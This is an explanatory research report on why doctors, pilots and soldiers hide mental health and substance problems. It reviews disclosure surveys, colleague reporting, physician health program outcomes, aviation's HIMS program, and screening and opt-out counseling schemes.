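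For *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) gave questionnaires to 612 UK military personnel in Iraq, and all but one completed them. The forms alternated between anonymous ones and ones that asked for a name, service number and address. The rate of probable PTSD was nearly three times as high on the anonymous forms, but only 15 people met the threshold on those forms and five on the others. The difference for common mental disorders was small enough that it could be due to chance. Fear and colleagues found this contrast puzzling and suggested that troops may see PTSD as a greater sign of weakness than common mental disorders.

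The two studies also differed in what a soldier risked by being honest. The British researchers promised everyone that commanders would not see the answers and that nobody would be referred for care, so they tested little more than the effect of writing down one's name. In the American assessment, a positive answer went on the soldier's record and could lead to further evaluation. Hospitals and airlines that screen staff by name are closer to the American case.

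### Doctors

Most surveys of doctors cover whether they avoid treatment or what they disclose to a licensing board. Katherine Gold and colleagues surveyed more than 2,100 US physicians who were mothers, through a closed Facebook group with about 57,000 members. The University of Michigan's *Fear of stigma or sanction keeps many doctors from revealing mental health issues* reports that nearly half believed they had met the definition of a mental illness at some point in their career but had not sought treatment. Some had written their own prescriptions or paid cash to avoid an insurance record.

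About one in three of the doctors surveyed had received a formal mental health diagnosis since medical school, and only 6% of these had reported it to their state board. The rules partly explain this low rate, so it doesn't measure concealment alone. State boards ask different questions, and most of the doctors thought their condition did not affect the care they gave. A doctor whose board asks only about current impairment can leave out a past episode of depression and still answer truthfully.

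A larger study, *Medical Licensure Questions and Physician Reluctance to Seek Care for Mental Health Conditions* (Dyrbye, West and colleagues, 2017), collected licensing forms from all 50 states and the District of Columbia and compared them with the attitudes of 5,829 physicians. It separated the boards that asked only about current impairment, or asked nothing about mental health, from those that asked more. Nearly 40% of the physicians said that concern for their license would make them reluctant to seek formal treatment, according to NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*. Dyrbye told The DO (2017) that physicians in states with overly broad questions were 20% more likely to be reluctant.

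The difference is modest. If the average is close to 40% and the gap between the two groups of states is 20%, about a third or more of the doctors must be reluctant even where the board asks only about impairment. Some of them may not know what their form says, or may not trust the board to limit itself to impairment. The comparison also cannot prove that the questions cause the reluctance, since the states differ in other ways. Changing the forms would probably help, but most of the reluctance would remain.

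Medical students seem to expect trouble from disclosing mental illness even before they have a license. Fletcher, Castle and colleagues (2020), in *An exploration of medical student attitudes towards disclosure of mental illness*, surveyed 175 students at the University of New Mexico. Asked about a mental health diagnosis, 51% said that if they had one they would not disclose it on the state's license application, and 63% would not disclose it when applying for a residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. Students who thought they had had a mental health condition before medical school were the least open, with 8% willing to tell the licensing board, compared with 28% of those who thought they had not. The French pilots showed the same pattern, which is a problem for any system that relies on self-report, because the people it most needs to identify are the least likely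 to disclose a problem.

About half of the students cited fear of stigma, nearly as many thought a diagnosis would be irrelevant to their performance, and 43% wanted to avoid the follow-up paperwork.

### Weighing help against exposure

Many of these answers fit a simple account of why people stay silent. A person discloses a problem when

expected benefit of help > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

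"Exposure" means the information reaches someone who can act on it to the person's disadvantage, such as a regulator or an employer. If several losses are possible, the total is the sum of each loss multiplied by its chance.

This example assumes that an airline pilot with depression would pay at most $20,000 for treatment and faces a 20% chance of a long wait. The FAA told Medical Xpress (2024) that it denies only about 0.1% of applicants who disclose a health issue.

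| Possible result of disclosing | Chance | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent end of flying career | 0.1% | $4,000,000 | $4,000 |
| Long wait without flying | 20% | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | | | $34,000 |

The expected loss of $34,000 is more than the $20,000 benefit, so the pilot says nothing. Nearly all of that loss comes from the wait, which is why the FAA's figure on denials may not reassure pilots. Dennis Tajer, the union spokesman, made a similar complaint to Medical Xpress, saying that the bureaucracy of getting back to work leads people to make poor choices. If faster decisions or better insurance reduced the cost of the wait to $50,000, the expected loss would fall to $14,000, and the pilot would come forward.

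The pilot acts on the odds they believe, whether or not they are correct. Someone who has heard that one in 20 pilots who disclose never fly again would put the expected loss from that outcome alone at $200,000. Joseph Emerson's mistaken belief about antidepressants had a similar effect. Many soldiers in Warner's study believed a rumor that a positive answer would delay their return home, though this was never official Army policy.

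Illness can also make treatment seem less valuable. Hopelessness is common in depression, and a pilot who expects treatment to fail might value it at only $5,000. Even the reduced loss of $14,000 would then outweigh the benefit. If this is right, protecting careers should do more for people early in their decline than for those already in crisis, who may no longer believe that anything can help.

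The best support for this account is the French pilots' answer to a hypothetical question. More than half (54.0%, or 78% of those who answered) said they would report their symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that doing so would not affect their career, but 15.4% said they would stay silent even then. People often overstate what they would do in a hypothetical situation, and pilots have an obvious interest in such a guarantee.

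Worry about careers cannot be the only reason people hide symptoms. In the British study, nobody faced referral, yet troops who gave their names reported less PTSD than those who answered anonymously. They were also less willing to admit that they would feel embarrassed or look weak if they sought help. Shame and being recognized in a waiting room can both count as losses in the formula. Elspeth Ritchie, a former Army psychiatrist, told Psychiatric News that a separate mental health waiting room reveals the diagnosis of any soldier who sits in it. But if every motive counts as a loss, the formula predicts nothing, because it fits any behavior. It is most useful for losses that can be estimated separately, such as pay, time and certification.

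### People with no license to lose

Many people in the general population don't disclose suicidal thoughts or behaviour, even without a professional penalty for doing so. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (Hallford et al., 2023) combined 94 studies covering more than a million people who had had suicidal thoughts or had planned or attempted suicide. On average, 45.9% had told another person.

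Disclosure rates varied widely between studies. Hallford and colleagues calculated that the rate in a new study could fall anywhere between 12% and 82%. After they removed outlying studies, the average barely changed and the range narrowed to between 36% and 56%, but only 33 of the 94 studies were left. The rate was lower among people who had died by suicide. Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don't tell anyone*, by one of the researchers, reports that close to 60% of them had no documented disclosure. Some may have told relatives who didn't remember the remark or didn't want to report it. The article also reports a disclosure rate of 38% among people who had suicidal thoughts in the past month, which is more relevant than the overall average to anyone trying to notice a crisis as it happens.

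A recent US survey found much more openness. In *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024), 75.6% of 1,074 adults who had ever had suicidal thoughts had told someone. The survey's broad definition of disclosure helps reconcile the two results. It counted any disclosure over a lifetime, to anyone from a spouse to an internet therapy program, so a person who confided in a friend 20 years ago and has been silent since counts as having disclosed.

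Among those who had told someone, 65.5% had told a partner, relative or friend, and only 34.8% a mental health professional. Doctors may have similar preferences. Hassan, Asmer and colleagues (2016) found in *Canadian Physicians' Attitudes towards Accessing Mental Health Resources* that 58.8% would prefer to tell a family member about a mental illness and 12.5% their own physician, though only about 2% of the doctors they contacted replied. Relatives and friends hold much of the information that employers and clinicians lack, but they don't always know what to do with it. On average, Rodriguez's participants rated most of the people they had told as neither helpful nor harmful.

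### Misjudging one's own state

People who think they are fine would not disclose distress even if it were completely safe to do so. Shanafelt, Kaups and colleagues (2014) suspected that many surgeons regard distress as a normal part of the job and do not know how they compare with their colleagues. In *An interactive individualized intervention to promote behavioral change to increase personal well-being*, they invited members of the American College of Surgeons to use an online tool that measured their well-being and gave them individual results. They concluded that surgeons do not reliably judge their own distress. After seeing their results, 47% said they intended to make specific changes. These were stated intentions, and people who volunteer for a well-being study may be more willing than most to make such promises. Still, the result suggests that private feedback can reach some people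 who would never have asked for help.

Symptom questionnaires partly get around the problem because they don't require people to recognize an illness. The PHQ-9 covers sleep, appetite and concentration, so a pilot can sincerely deny being depressed and still score above the threshold. Some of Wu's 233 pilots may have been in that position, so the gap between their scores and the few recorded diagnoses reflects a mixture of hiding, not knowing and false positives. The method works less well for mania, because a questionnaire about low mood and fatigue will probably miss someone who sleeps three hours a night and has never felt better.

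## What program records show about reporting by colleagues

When people don't disclose their own decline, someone else has to report it. Physician health programs record who referred each doctor and how the doctor did afterward. These records are some of the best evidence on this kind of reporting, though they mostly concern addiction and include only doctors whom somebody eventually noticed.

### How ill doctors come to notice

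McLellan, Skipper and colleagues (2008), in *Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians*, examined the records of 904 doctors who entered 16 US state programs between 1995 and 2001. All had been diagnosed with substance misuse or dependence, most often involving alcohol (50%) or opiates (36%). A licensing board, hospital, insurer or other agency had formally required 55% to enter. Families, colleagues and employers had pressed the other 45% informally, with an implied threat of formal action.

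Those shares add up to 100%, so by this count nobody came entirely on their own initiative. That may partly reflect how the programs sorted their cases, since doctors can refer themselves. I.M. Matters (2019), the magazine of the American College of Physicians, describes a doctor who recognized her own addiction and dealt with it before it affected her patients, though she may be an exception. *Characteristics and outcomes of doctors in a substance dependence monitoring programme* (Brewster, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2008) found that two-thirds of the first 100 doctors in an Ontario program had enrolled to satisfy the medical regulator.

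The American doctors had misused alcohol or drugs for five years on average. Seventeen percent had been through treatment before, and the same share had been arrested for an alcohol or drug offense, so the police sometimes had evidence of a problem before the program did. The misuse may have been mild in the early years, so colleagues didn't necessarily overlook obvious signs for all that time. The average also leaves out doctors whom nobody ever reported, some of whom may have misused alcohol or drugs for much longer.

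### Why colleagues stay silent

DesRoches and colleagues (2010), in *Physicians' perceptions, preparedness for reporting, and experiences*, surveyed US doctors in seven specialties, and 1,891 (64%) responded. Seventeen percent had direct personal knowledge of an impaired or incompetent colleague in their own hospital, group or practice. Two-thirds of these doctors had reported the colleague to an authority. Because the survey combined impairment with incompetence, it can't show whether doctors treat impaired colleagues differently from incompetent ones.

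*Physicians reluctant to report impaired colleagues, study says* (O'Reilly, 2010) lists the reasons doctors gave for not reporting. Each doctor could choose more than one.

| Reason for not reporting | Share |
|---|---|
| Someone else was taking care of the problem | 19% |
| Nothing would happen as a result | 15% |
| Fear of retribution | 12% |
| Not their responsibility | 10% |
| The colleague would face excessive punishment | 9% |
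| Did not know how to report | 8% |
| It could easily happen to them | 8% |

O'Reilly presents these as shares of the doctors who stayed silent, but the counts don't fit. Fifty-eight doctors gave the first reason, which is 19% of about 305, roughly the number who knew of such a colleague. Only about 100 doctors stayed silent. If all 58 were among them, more than half of the silent doctors thought someone else was dealing with it.

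This matters because several people often know about the same doctor. If three colleagues each have a two-in-three chance of reporting, and they decide independently, the chance that all three stay silent is 1 in 27. But colleagues who wait for one another do not decide independently, so the chance could be much higher. Catherine DesRoches told O'Reilly that reporting should be confidential and that doctors who report should learn how the case is progressing. Such feedback might also help with the second most common reason for not reporting, the belief that nothing would happen.

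Officials at the American Medical Association (AMA) disagreed about how bad the results were. Matthew Wynia, who directed its ethics institute, called them "a frontal assault on a basic premise of medical professionalism". Edward Langston, one of its trustees, replied that only about 5% of all the doctors surveyed had failed to report someone. Langston's arithmetic is right, but his figure includes the 83% who knew of nobody to report, so the one-in-three figure is a more useful measure of what doctors do when they know of someone to report. Neither figure covers impaired doctors whose colleagues noticed nothing.

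Reporting also varied by specialty and workplace. Among doctors who knew of a problem colleague, 77% of psychiatrists had reported one, compared with 54% of pediatricians. Doctors in hospitals and medical schools were the most likely to report, while those in solo or two-doctor practices were less likely. A doctor with a single partner would find it hard to report that partner anonymously and might have to take on all the partner's patients.

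Colleagues may also doubt what they have seen. In *Deciding Whether To Refer a Colleague to a Physician Health Program* (Boyd, 2015), J. Wesley Boyd, a psychiatrist and critic of physician health programs, describes the difficulty. A doctor who seems drunk may be short of sleep, and an irritable one may be having trouble at home. The person reporting may stand to gain patients or status if the colleague has to leave. A mistaken report can harm the doctor, because a licensing board may ask them to stop practicing while it investigates.

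*Current Psychiatry*'s *Impaired physicians* (2010) notes that families may want to protect the doctor's career and income, and that patients may be reluctant to complain about someone they rely on for care. It describes "Dr. S", a psychiatrist with a successful practice and a seemingly perfect life, who was enraged when his wife or friends suggested he get help. His colleagues whispered about his mood swings for years without confronting him, until a nurse and a patient made formal complaints of sexual misconduct.

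### Does work fail last?

Articles about ill doctors often state that work performance is the last thing to suffer. If this is right, colleagues will have difficulty noticing decline early. A doctor interviewed by I.M. Matters said that family life often suffers first and that things must get "fairly dysfunctional before the workplace is affected".

The claim goes back at least to Talbott and Benson (1980), in *Impaired physicians*, who described addicted doctors as declining in a fixed order. They withdraw from family and community, then change jobs, often repeatedly. Next their physical health deteriorates, and finally they can no longer function at the office or hospital. Collins (1998), in *New hope for impaired physicians*, gave a similar sequence that starts with marital problems and ends with problems at work. Ross (2003), in *Identifying an Impaired Physician*, repeated that job performance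 is often the last thing to suffer, and took his list of signs from a textbook chapter that Talbott had co-written.

The support for this order is mostly clinical experience. Collins introduces his account with "in our experience", and so does the article *Problem Doctors*, which extends the claim from substance abuse to "mental and behavioral issues". Experienced clinicians may well be right, but they see a selected group of doctors. A doctor whose work failed first might lose their job for incompetence and never reach an addiction specialist, and one whose work never failed might not come to anyone's attention.

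People may also notice a doctor's problem last at work, even if work is not the last part of the doctor's life to suffer. A spouse sees the doctor every day, whereas a hospital may not examine the quality of the doctor's care until a patient complains. Collins adds that office staff and relatives often cover up mistakes.

Two findings support the claim for alcohol and drugs. Collins cites a study in which 11% of medical students met research criteria for drug or alcohol abuse. Those who abused alcohol got better grades and higher scores on a national exam than those who did not, and their drinking had no discernible effect on their later hospital training. In McLellan and colleagues' records, only 10 of 159 documented relapses happened on duty or on call. But those doctors knew the programs were testing them and could visit their workplaces unannounced, so they had unusually strong reasons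 to stay sober at work.

It is plausible that addiction often harms home life before work, but this order has not been proven to be fixed. There is even less support for the same order in depression, which can impair concentration and energy and so might affect work early. Still, few of the pilots in the 2015 anonymous survey said their symptoms made it very difficult to function, including at work.

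The table below groups signs of substance misuse that Collins, Ross and *Current Psychiatry* describe. Most appear outside work or could have an innocent explanation.

| Area of life | Signs | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Fights about drug use, separation, withdrawal from friends | Spouse, relatives |
| Mood and behavior | Angry outbursts, secrecy, paranoia, mood swings | Family, colleagues |
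| Law and money | Drunk driving, irregular prescriptions, debts | Police, pharmacists, family |
| Physical state | Tremor, weight changes, poor hygiene | Family, colleagues |
| Career | Repeated job changes | New employers |
| Daily work | Lateness, odd hours, unanswered calls, poor records, errors | Colleagues, patients |

Healthy people show many such signs too. Lawson and Boyd (2018), in *How broad are state physician health program descriptions of physician impairment?*, randomly chose 25 descriptions of impairment from the programs' websites and showed them to 199 full-time workers from the general population. Half of the workers saw a narrowly worded version. Of these, 70.9% said at least one description applied to them, and 59.2% said more than one did.

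If hardly any of these workers were impaired, a program that acted on a single sign would have a specificity of about 29%. Requiring two signs would raise it only to about 41%, so even two signs together are weak evidence. Specificity would be somewhat higher for reports by colleagues, because they cannot see everything a person knows about themselves. A chatbot company that watched for mentions of a failing marriage or a drunk-driving charge would have the same problem.

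### What happens after referral

Most of the doctors began formal treatment with a residential stay, which averaged 72 days. After treatment, the programs monitored them for about five years. The doctors had to call every workday to find out whether they had been selected for a drug test, and staff made unannounced visits to their workplaces. McLellan and colleagues could trace the outcomes of 802 of the 904 doctors.

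| Outcome | Doctors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the monitoring contract | 515 of 802 | 64% |
| Had the contract extended | 132 of 802 | 16% |
| Failed to complete it | 155 of 802 | 19% |
| Tested positive at least once, among those who completed or had an extension | 126 of 647 | 19% |
| Licensed and working after five years | 631 of 802 | 79% |
| Lost their license | 87 of 802 | 11% |
| Died | 30 of 802 | 4% |

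These are good results for addiction. McLellan and colleagues cite relapse rates of 40–60% within six months of ordinary treatment. The Ontario program's results were similarly good, with 85% of its doctors completing monitoring and 71% having no known relapse. But it enrolled doctors only after successful treatment, when they were already in early remission, which gave its group an advantage.

The figure for positive tests looks better than it should because it leaves out the 155 doctors who failed the program. At least 48 of them lost their licenses after a serious relapse. Across all 802 doctors, 521 (65%) stayed in the program or completed it without a positive test. Missing data affects the employment figure less. Of the 102 doctors the researchers could not trace, 78 had transferred to another state's program, generally in good standing, and 24 had moved away without telling anyone.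 Even if none of the 102 was working at five years, 70% of the original group would have been licensed and working.

Neither study had a comparison group. Unlike most people who get addiction treatment, doctors have careers to return to and usually more money, and they also received longer treatment and far more testing. The study cannot separate the effect of the program from the effect of having so much to lose. The 16 American programs were the ones with electronic records and may have been among the best funded or best led, as McLellan and colleagues acknowledge. The programs' own staff extracted the data under the researchers' supervision, and one of the four researchers worked for Alabama's program.

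The most important result for psychological crisis is that six doctors died by suicide while they were in the programs. Among 802 people over about five years, that is roughly 150 deaths per 100,000 a year, several times the rate among American men, though an estimate based on six deaths is imprecise. Intensive monitoring for drugs and alcohol did not prevent these deaths, but because addiction also raises the risk of suicide, we can't tell from the rate whether the programs raised or lowered that risk.

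About a third of the doctors received antidepressants for depression or anxiety alongside their addiction, but the study didn't measure whether their mood improved. Its results are therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a doctor with depression alone, and even weaker evidence about chatbot users, who, unlike the doctors, face no compulsion.

### The dispute over coercion

Critics question how physician health programs use their power. Boyd, who had worked with such programs for 18 years, argues that doctors sent by an employer or board generally have to accept whatever the program recommends or stop practicing. Its recommendations can include an evaluation lasting several days and 30 to 90 days of inpatient treatment, which he says insurance generally does not cover. But McLellan and colleagues report that insurance typically pays part of the cost of treatment.

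Boyd also objects to the financial ties between programs and treatment centers. The centers depend on the programs for patients, and many sponsor the programs' meetings. In Massachusetts, a doctor who disputes a recommendation has to sue, and in many states there is no way to appeal. Boyd has seen some programs report weak positive tests to licensing boards even though frequent use of alcohol-based hand sanitizer could explain them. He also cites a class action in Michigan, in which health professionals alleged that the state's program forced them into unnecessary treatment under threat of suspension.

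The North Carolina Office of the State Auditor's *North Carolina Physicians Health Program* (2014) is an unusually detailed outside check on such complaints, in this case several doctors' allegations that the program intimidated people into treatment they did not need. Boyd advised the auditors. Outside experts reviewed a random sample of 110 of the program's 1,140 case files from ten years and found enough evidence in every file to justify the referral.

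That counts against the claim that unjustified referrals were common in North Carolina, but it doesn't rule them out. Even if all 110 sampled files justified the referral, around 30 of the 1,140 might not, at the usual 95% confidence level. A file can also appear to justify a referral but rest on a mistaken evaluation.

The auditors were much more critical of the safeguards, and concluded that abuse could happen without anyone detecting it:

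- Doctors who disputed an evaluation could not see their own records or attend the meeting about their complaint. The officials who had assessed them presented the complaint and helped decide it.
- Members of the state medical board sat on the same committee, so the board could have learned the names of doctors who had entered confidentially.
- Treatment centers that received the program's patients had contributed about $13,700 to its 2012 retreat.
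- The same centers carried out evaluations and sold treatment, which could cost $46,000 for 12 weeks. About 13% of the doctors treated in 2012 had their evaluation and treatment at the same center.

The medical board accepted the recommendations, withdrew its members from the committee and promised regular evaluations of the program. It also stressed that the auditors had found no abuse. The North Carolina Office of the State Auditor's *North Carolina Physicians Health Program Follow-Up Audit* (2019) concluded that the program had made the necessary changes. Doctors could now see their records and bring disputes to an independent panel of three medical professionals. Seven doctors had used the panel, out of 332 cases over two years. The auditors confirmed that the panel followed fair procedures, but they did not check whether the evaluations were medically correct. Some of the state's doctors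 and patients still distrusted the program after the 2014 audit, according to ABC11's *I-Team*.

Critics have also raised objections based on disability law. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally lets an employer require a medical examination only when it is job-related and necessary for the business. A diagnosis alone, or a vague sign that most healthy workers also show, is a poor reason to demand one. The programs' national federation accepts part of this argument, since its guidance says that a doctor can have a disability and still practice safely. Cases are harder when a colleague has good reason for concern but no evidence of unsafe work.

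McLellan and colleagues defend combining pressure with help. They argue that if punishment were the only result, colleagues would be less willing to refer anyone, and more doctors would stay ill and undetected. Their argument also supports strong appeal rights. Some doctors in the DesRoches survey kept quiet because they feared a colleague would be punished too harshly, and a program with a reputation for unfair evaluations would give them more reason to stay silent.

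### HIMS, the program for pilots

The closest equivalent in US aviation is HIMS, which began in 1974 as the Human Intervention Motivational Study. It brings together airlines, volunteer pilots, health professionals and the FAA to identify pilots with substance use disorders, get them treated and monitor their return to flying. More than 90% of participants have an alcohol use disorder.

Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review HIMS and a similar program for flight attendants. The FAA and the sponsors in Congress presumed that both programs were models for other transport workers. The resulting report, *Substance Misuse Programs in Commercial Aviation* (2023), explains why the committee could not confirm this for HIMS. The FAA and the pilots' union ALPA, which keeps the data, refused to share detailed records. The committee then proposed that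 ALPA analyze the records itself, with names removed, but ALPA refused that too. The FAA also declined to make ALPA release the data, although their contract states that the government owns them.

As a result, the committee could not substantiate the claims that HIMS and the FAA make about the program's success. Pilots may recover as often as doctors do, but nobody outside the program can check.

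The committee had better evidence that HIMS misses many pilots. HIMS treats roughly 1.5% of pilots but estimates that 8–12% have a substance use disorder. The committee calculated a rate of 13–15% from the research literature. On these figures, the program reaches between one in ten and one in five of the pilots who need it. The gap may be smaller, because the higher estimate assumes that pilots resemble the general population, and because some pilots may get treatment privately.

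Regular medical examinations flag substance misuse in only 0.5% of pilots, compared with more than 14% in typical screening of the general population, so they don't make up for gaps in reporting by colleagues. The committee recommended that examiners use validated screening questions and suggested that the FAA stop routinely requiring a pilot's full treatment records.

The flight attendants' program did share its data, but the committee had answers one year after treatment for only 211 of 990 treatment episodes. In 97.6% of those 211, the flight attendants said they were in recovery. If everyone who didn't reply had relapsed, the recovery rate would be 21%. The actual rate is probably much higher, but it can't be determined from these data.

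In August 2026, the FAA agreed to review a pilot advocacy group's petition to reform HIMS (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Accepts HIMS Reform Petition For Review*). The group wants changes to how HIMS monitors pilots, how the FAA reviews their medical cases, and how they can regain an unrestricted medical certificate. Data on how pilots fare under different lengths and intensities of monitoring would help the FAA decide, and HIMS may already have some.

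## What screening and peer support programs achieve

Colleagues report only people whose problems they notice and whom they are willing to name. Some institutions therefore offer all staff a questionnaire, book counseling for every trainee, or test every doctor above a certain age. Others try to make it safer to come forward, through confidential peer support or gentler licensing rules.

### An anonymous questionnaire with a personal reply

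The Interactive Screening Program, developed by the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, lets people describe their symptoms to a counselor anonymously. The University of California, San Diego adopted it for doctors and medical students in 2009, after about one of them had died by suicide each year for a decade. None of those who died had sought help from the university's well-being committee. The program expanded to pharmacy students in 2010, and to nurses and all other health system staff in 2016.

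Zhang, Zisook and colleagues (2025), in *Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors Among Health Care Trainees, Staff and Faculty*, describe how it works:

1. At least once a year, the university emails an invitation that promises confidentiality and links to the questionnaire.
2. The person creates an anonymous online account.
3. They answer questions about depression, distress, drinking, drug use, eating, suicidal thoughts, past attempts and current treatment. Questions about age, gender and ethnicity are optional.
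4. Software scores the answers and sorts the person into one of three tiers.
5. A counselor reads every questionnaire and writes a personal reply. In a version for the university's graduate students, replies arrive within 24 to 48 hours, according to a University of California presentation.
6. The person can continue the exchange through the website without giving a name. If they leave an email address, the system encrypts it.
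7. The counselor recommends evaluation or treatment to suit the tier, and the person decides whether to accept.

The tiers depend mainly on the PHQ-9, the depression questionnaire that the pilot survey also used.

| Tier | Who belongs in it |
|---|---|
| High risk | Anyone with current suicidal thoughts or behaviors |
| High risk | PHQ-9 score of 15 or more, with frequent intense distress such as hopelessness or anger |
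| High risk | Score of 10–14, with a past suicide attempt, a problem with alcohol, drugs or eating, or difficulty functioning |
| Moderate risk | Score of 10–14 without any of these |
| Low risk | Everyone else |

Because participants are anonymous, the counselor can't phone someone who reports a suicide plan and never opens the reply, or ask a relative to check on them. The program accepts this limitation because many of the people it wants to reach would not answer under their own names.

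### What 15 years of answers show

Between May 2009 and June 2024, 5,898 people completed the questionnaire.

| Group | Number | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Any current suicidal thoughts or behaviors | 1,071 | 18.2% |
| Had thought about taking their own life | 613 | 10.4% |
| Had planned ways of doing so | 247 | 4.2% |
| At least moderate depression score | 2,284 | 38.7% |
| High-risk tier | 3,015 | 51.1% |
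| In treatment with medication, therapy or both | 1,580 | 26.8% |

Most of the 18.2% were probably not in crisis, since the figure includes anyone who had sometimes wished to be dead. Because the respondents were volunteers, we can't use the figures to estimate how common suicidal thoughts are among the university's staff.

Screening reveals a lot of untreated illness. Of the 2,284 people with at least moderate depression scores, only 819 (35.9%) were in treatment. Surprisingly, among people with similar depression scores and the same history of suicide attempts, those with current suicidal thoughts were not clearly more likely to be in treatment than those without. Doctors were less likely to be in treatment (23%) than nurses (34%), though only about 370 of the respondents were fully trained doctors.

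A depression score alone would have missed 251 (23%) of the 1,071 people with suicidal thoughts or behaviors, because they scored below the usual threshold for depression. Hopelessness and loneliness were the feelings most strongly linked to suicidal thoughts, with odds about three times and two and a half times as high. But nearly a quarter of all respondents felt intensely lonely, so loneliness is a weak sign by itself. Anger and anxiety added almost nothing once the other feelings were taken into account.

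The high-risk tier is very broad. Everyone who reported a suicide plan belongs in it, but they make up only 247 of its 3,015 members. If a suicide plan is used as a rough stand-in for psychological crisis, the tier's positive predictive value is about 8%. The tier is also broader than its published criteria. At least 744 members had no suicidal thoughts and a depression score below 10, and none of the criteria, read literally, covers them. The software may have placed people in the tier for a past suicide attempt or a drinking problem alone.

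A tier that includes half of all respondents is tolerable here because it only changes the wording of the letter a counselor sends to everyone. A tier that broad would be useless for deciding whom to remove from duty.

### How many people accept help

Screening is useful only if some of the people it identifies get help. *E-Health Interventions for Suicide Prevention* (Christensen, Batterham and O'Dea, 2014) reviews the research on online screening, including three studies of the Interactive Screening Program at universities. About 10–20% of the at-risk students agreed to a referral, and fewer received any services.

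If the same share of the 3,015 people in UC San Diego's high-risk tier had accepted a referral, that would be 300 to 600 people over 15 years, or 20 to 40 a year. This is a rough guess, since hospital staff may respond differently from students. It would still be a reasonable result for a program that started with one full-time counselor and a software license.

Zhang and colleagues write that the program has connected more than 280,000 people to professional help at over 200 institutions, an average of about 1,400 per institution. If only 10–20% of at-risk people accept a referral, reaching that average would take 7,000 to 14,000 at-risk respondents per institution. UC San Diego, one of the longest-running sites, had about 3,000. The 280,000 may therefore include everyone who received a counselor's reply, whether or not they accepted a referral.

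Nobody has shown that UC San Diego's program prevents suicides. Its results include no comparison group and no data on deaths. *Supporting Healthcare Workers Well-Being and Suicide Prevention* (Zisook, Doran and colleagues, 2024) treats the program's referrals as evidence that it is effective, but a referral shows only that someone took a next step. Some of these people might have found a therapist anyway, and others may have gone once and stopped. None of the screening studies that Christensen and colleagues reviewed had a control group either.

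Two other studies in that review are encouraging. At a children's hospital, 65% of adolescents in the emergency department agreed to an online screen, and assessments by a social worker or psychiatrist rose by 47%. The patients were already in a hospital, so they had no appointment to arrange. In a study of university students, fewer than 3% reported a negative experience from answering questions about suicide and self-harm. Students with a history of suicidal thoughts or behavior felt more discomfort than others but also found the questions more thought-provoking.

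### Appointments booked for everyone

A questionnaire requires someone to open an email, answer honestly and accept a referral. Some hospitals avoid these steps by booking a counseling session for every trainee doctor, who has to cancel if they don't want to attend.

*Use of an Opt-Out vs Opt-In Strategy* (2024) describes a trial of this approach at Riverside Community Hospital in California. For seven months, the hospital advertised free, confidential therapy by video to its 114 residents (trainee doctors). Seven of them (6%) made an appointment. The hospital then booked sessions for the other 107, and 59 (55%) attended. Twenty-three of those who attended chose to have more sessions.

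The default was one of several changes. The sessions took place during teaching time, which residents could miss without giving a reason. An outside clinic provided the therapy and did not tell the hospital who attended. The therapists introduced themselves to the residents beforehand, and the hospital described the sessions as an elective part of the curriculum. Because everyone had an appointment, leaving a class to attend one revealed nothing, and residents openly said where they were going. The study can't separate the effects of these changes, and it did not assign residents at random.

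Booking appointments by default may especially help people whose depression makes treatment seem pointless, because they will have an appointment unless they cancel it, even if they don't believe in the treatment.

Results at other hospitals varied widely. The Maryland figures come from *Effects of Scheduled Employee Assistance Program Meetings on Resident Utilization* (Fletke, Millstein and colleagues, 2026), and the Colorado and West Virginia figures come from *How the opt-out approach works* (The Hospitalist).

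| Program | Trainees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Riverside, California | 107 booked | 55% attended |
| Maryland | 23 booked, 19 not booked (survey respondents) | 74% of the first group attended at least once, 32% of the second |
| Colorado | 80 booked | 29% attended, 56% canceled, 15% did not show up |
| West Virginia | 239 booked | 3% canceled |

Free time may be necessary for trainees to attend, but not sufficient. Incoming trainees in Maryland mentioned lack of time more often than any other barrier, but most first-year trainees in Colorado did not attend even though they got half a day off whether they went or not.

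In Maryland, booking mostly led to single visits. The share of trainees who went more than once was almost the same in both groups, at 13% and 11%, and their well-being scores did not differ. Only 17% of the trainees answered the survey, and the two groups came largely from different specialties, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

The Hospitalist reports that in West Virginia, visits that residents arranged themselves rose from none in 2014–15 to 23 in 2018–19, while visits that the program ordered fell from 12 to three. One explanation is that residents sought help earlier, before anyone had to send them. Riverside may have seen a similar effect. About two residents a month arranged therapy after it returned to ordinary advertising, compared with one a month before the trial. But attitudes toward therapy were changing elsewhere too, and Riverside's first period fell during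 the pandemic.

For concealed decline, it matters most whether the people in trouble attend. The Maryland survey offers weak evidence that they do. Trainees who kept their first appointment had scores indicating more distress than those who skipped it, but only six skipped it, and the difference could be due to chance. The paper's averages are also inconsistent with one another. Even full attendance would not solve the problem, since a resident determined to hide can spend the session discussing sleep and time management. The session does still give them a named person to call later.

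### Testing older clinicians at Yale

Yale New Haven Hospital chose a method that doesn't depend on honesty. Clinicians aged 70 or older who want to renew their right to practice there must take an eye examination and 16 tests of memory, attention and other mental abilities, according to the Credentialing Resource Center's *Yale New Haven hospital sued over aging clinician assessment policy*. They repeat the process every two years.

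*Cognitive testing of older clinicians prior to recredentialing* (Cooney and Balcezak, 2020) reported the first results. Of 141 clinicians, most of them doctors, 18 (about 13%) had deficits likely to affect their ability to practice independently. According to The Hospitalist, six of them retired and the other 12 agreed to work only under close supervision. Another 24% had minor abnormalities and were due to be retested a year later.

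Cooney said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Yale study sheds light on cognitive abilities of physicians over 70* that none of the 18 had previously come to the hospital's attention over their ability to practice. This is strong evidence that routine testing finds problems that colleagues miss or keep to themselves. The result may slightly overstate how much colleagues miss, because doctors whose decline was already obvious may have retired before they needed to renew.

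The tests can't show how many of the 18 were unsafe. A low score predicts trouble at work, but the hospital acted before anyone could see whether the prediction was right. Other programs reached quite different results. KFF Health News' *When the Doctor Needs a Checkup* reports that the University of Virginia has screened about 200 older practitioners and that the results significantly changed a doctor's practice or privileges in only four cases, or 2%. The two hospitals probably differ in their tests, their doctors and what they consider serious.

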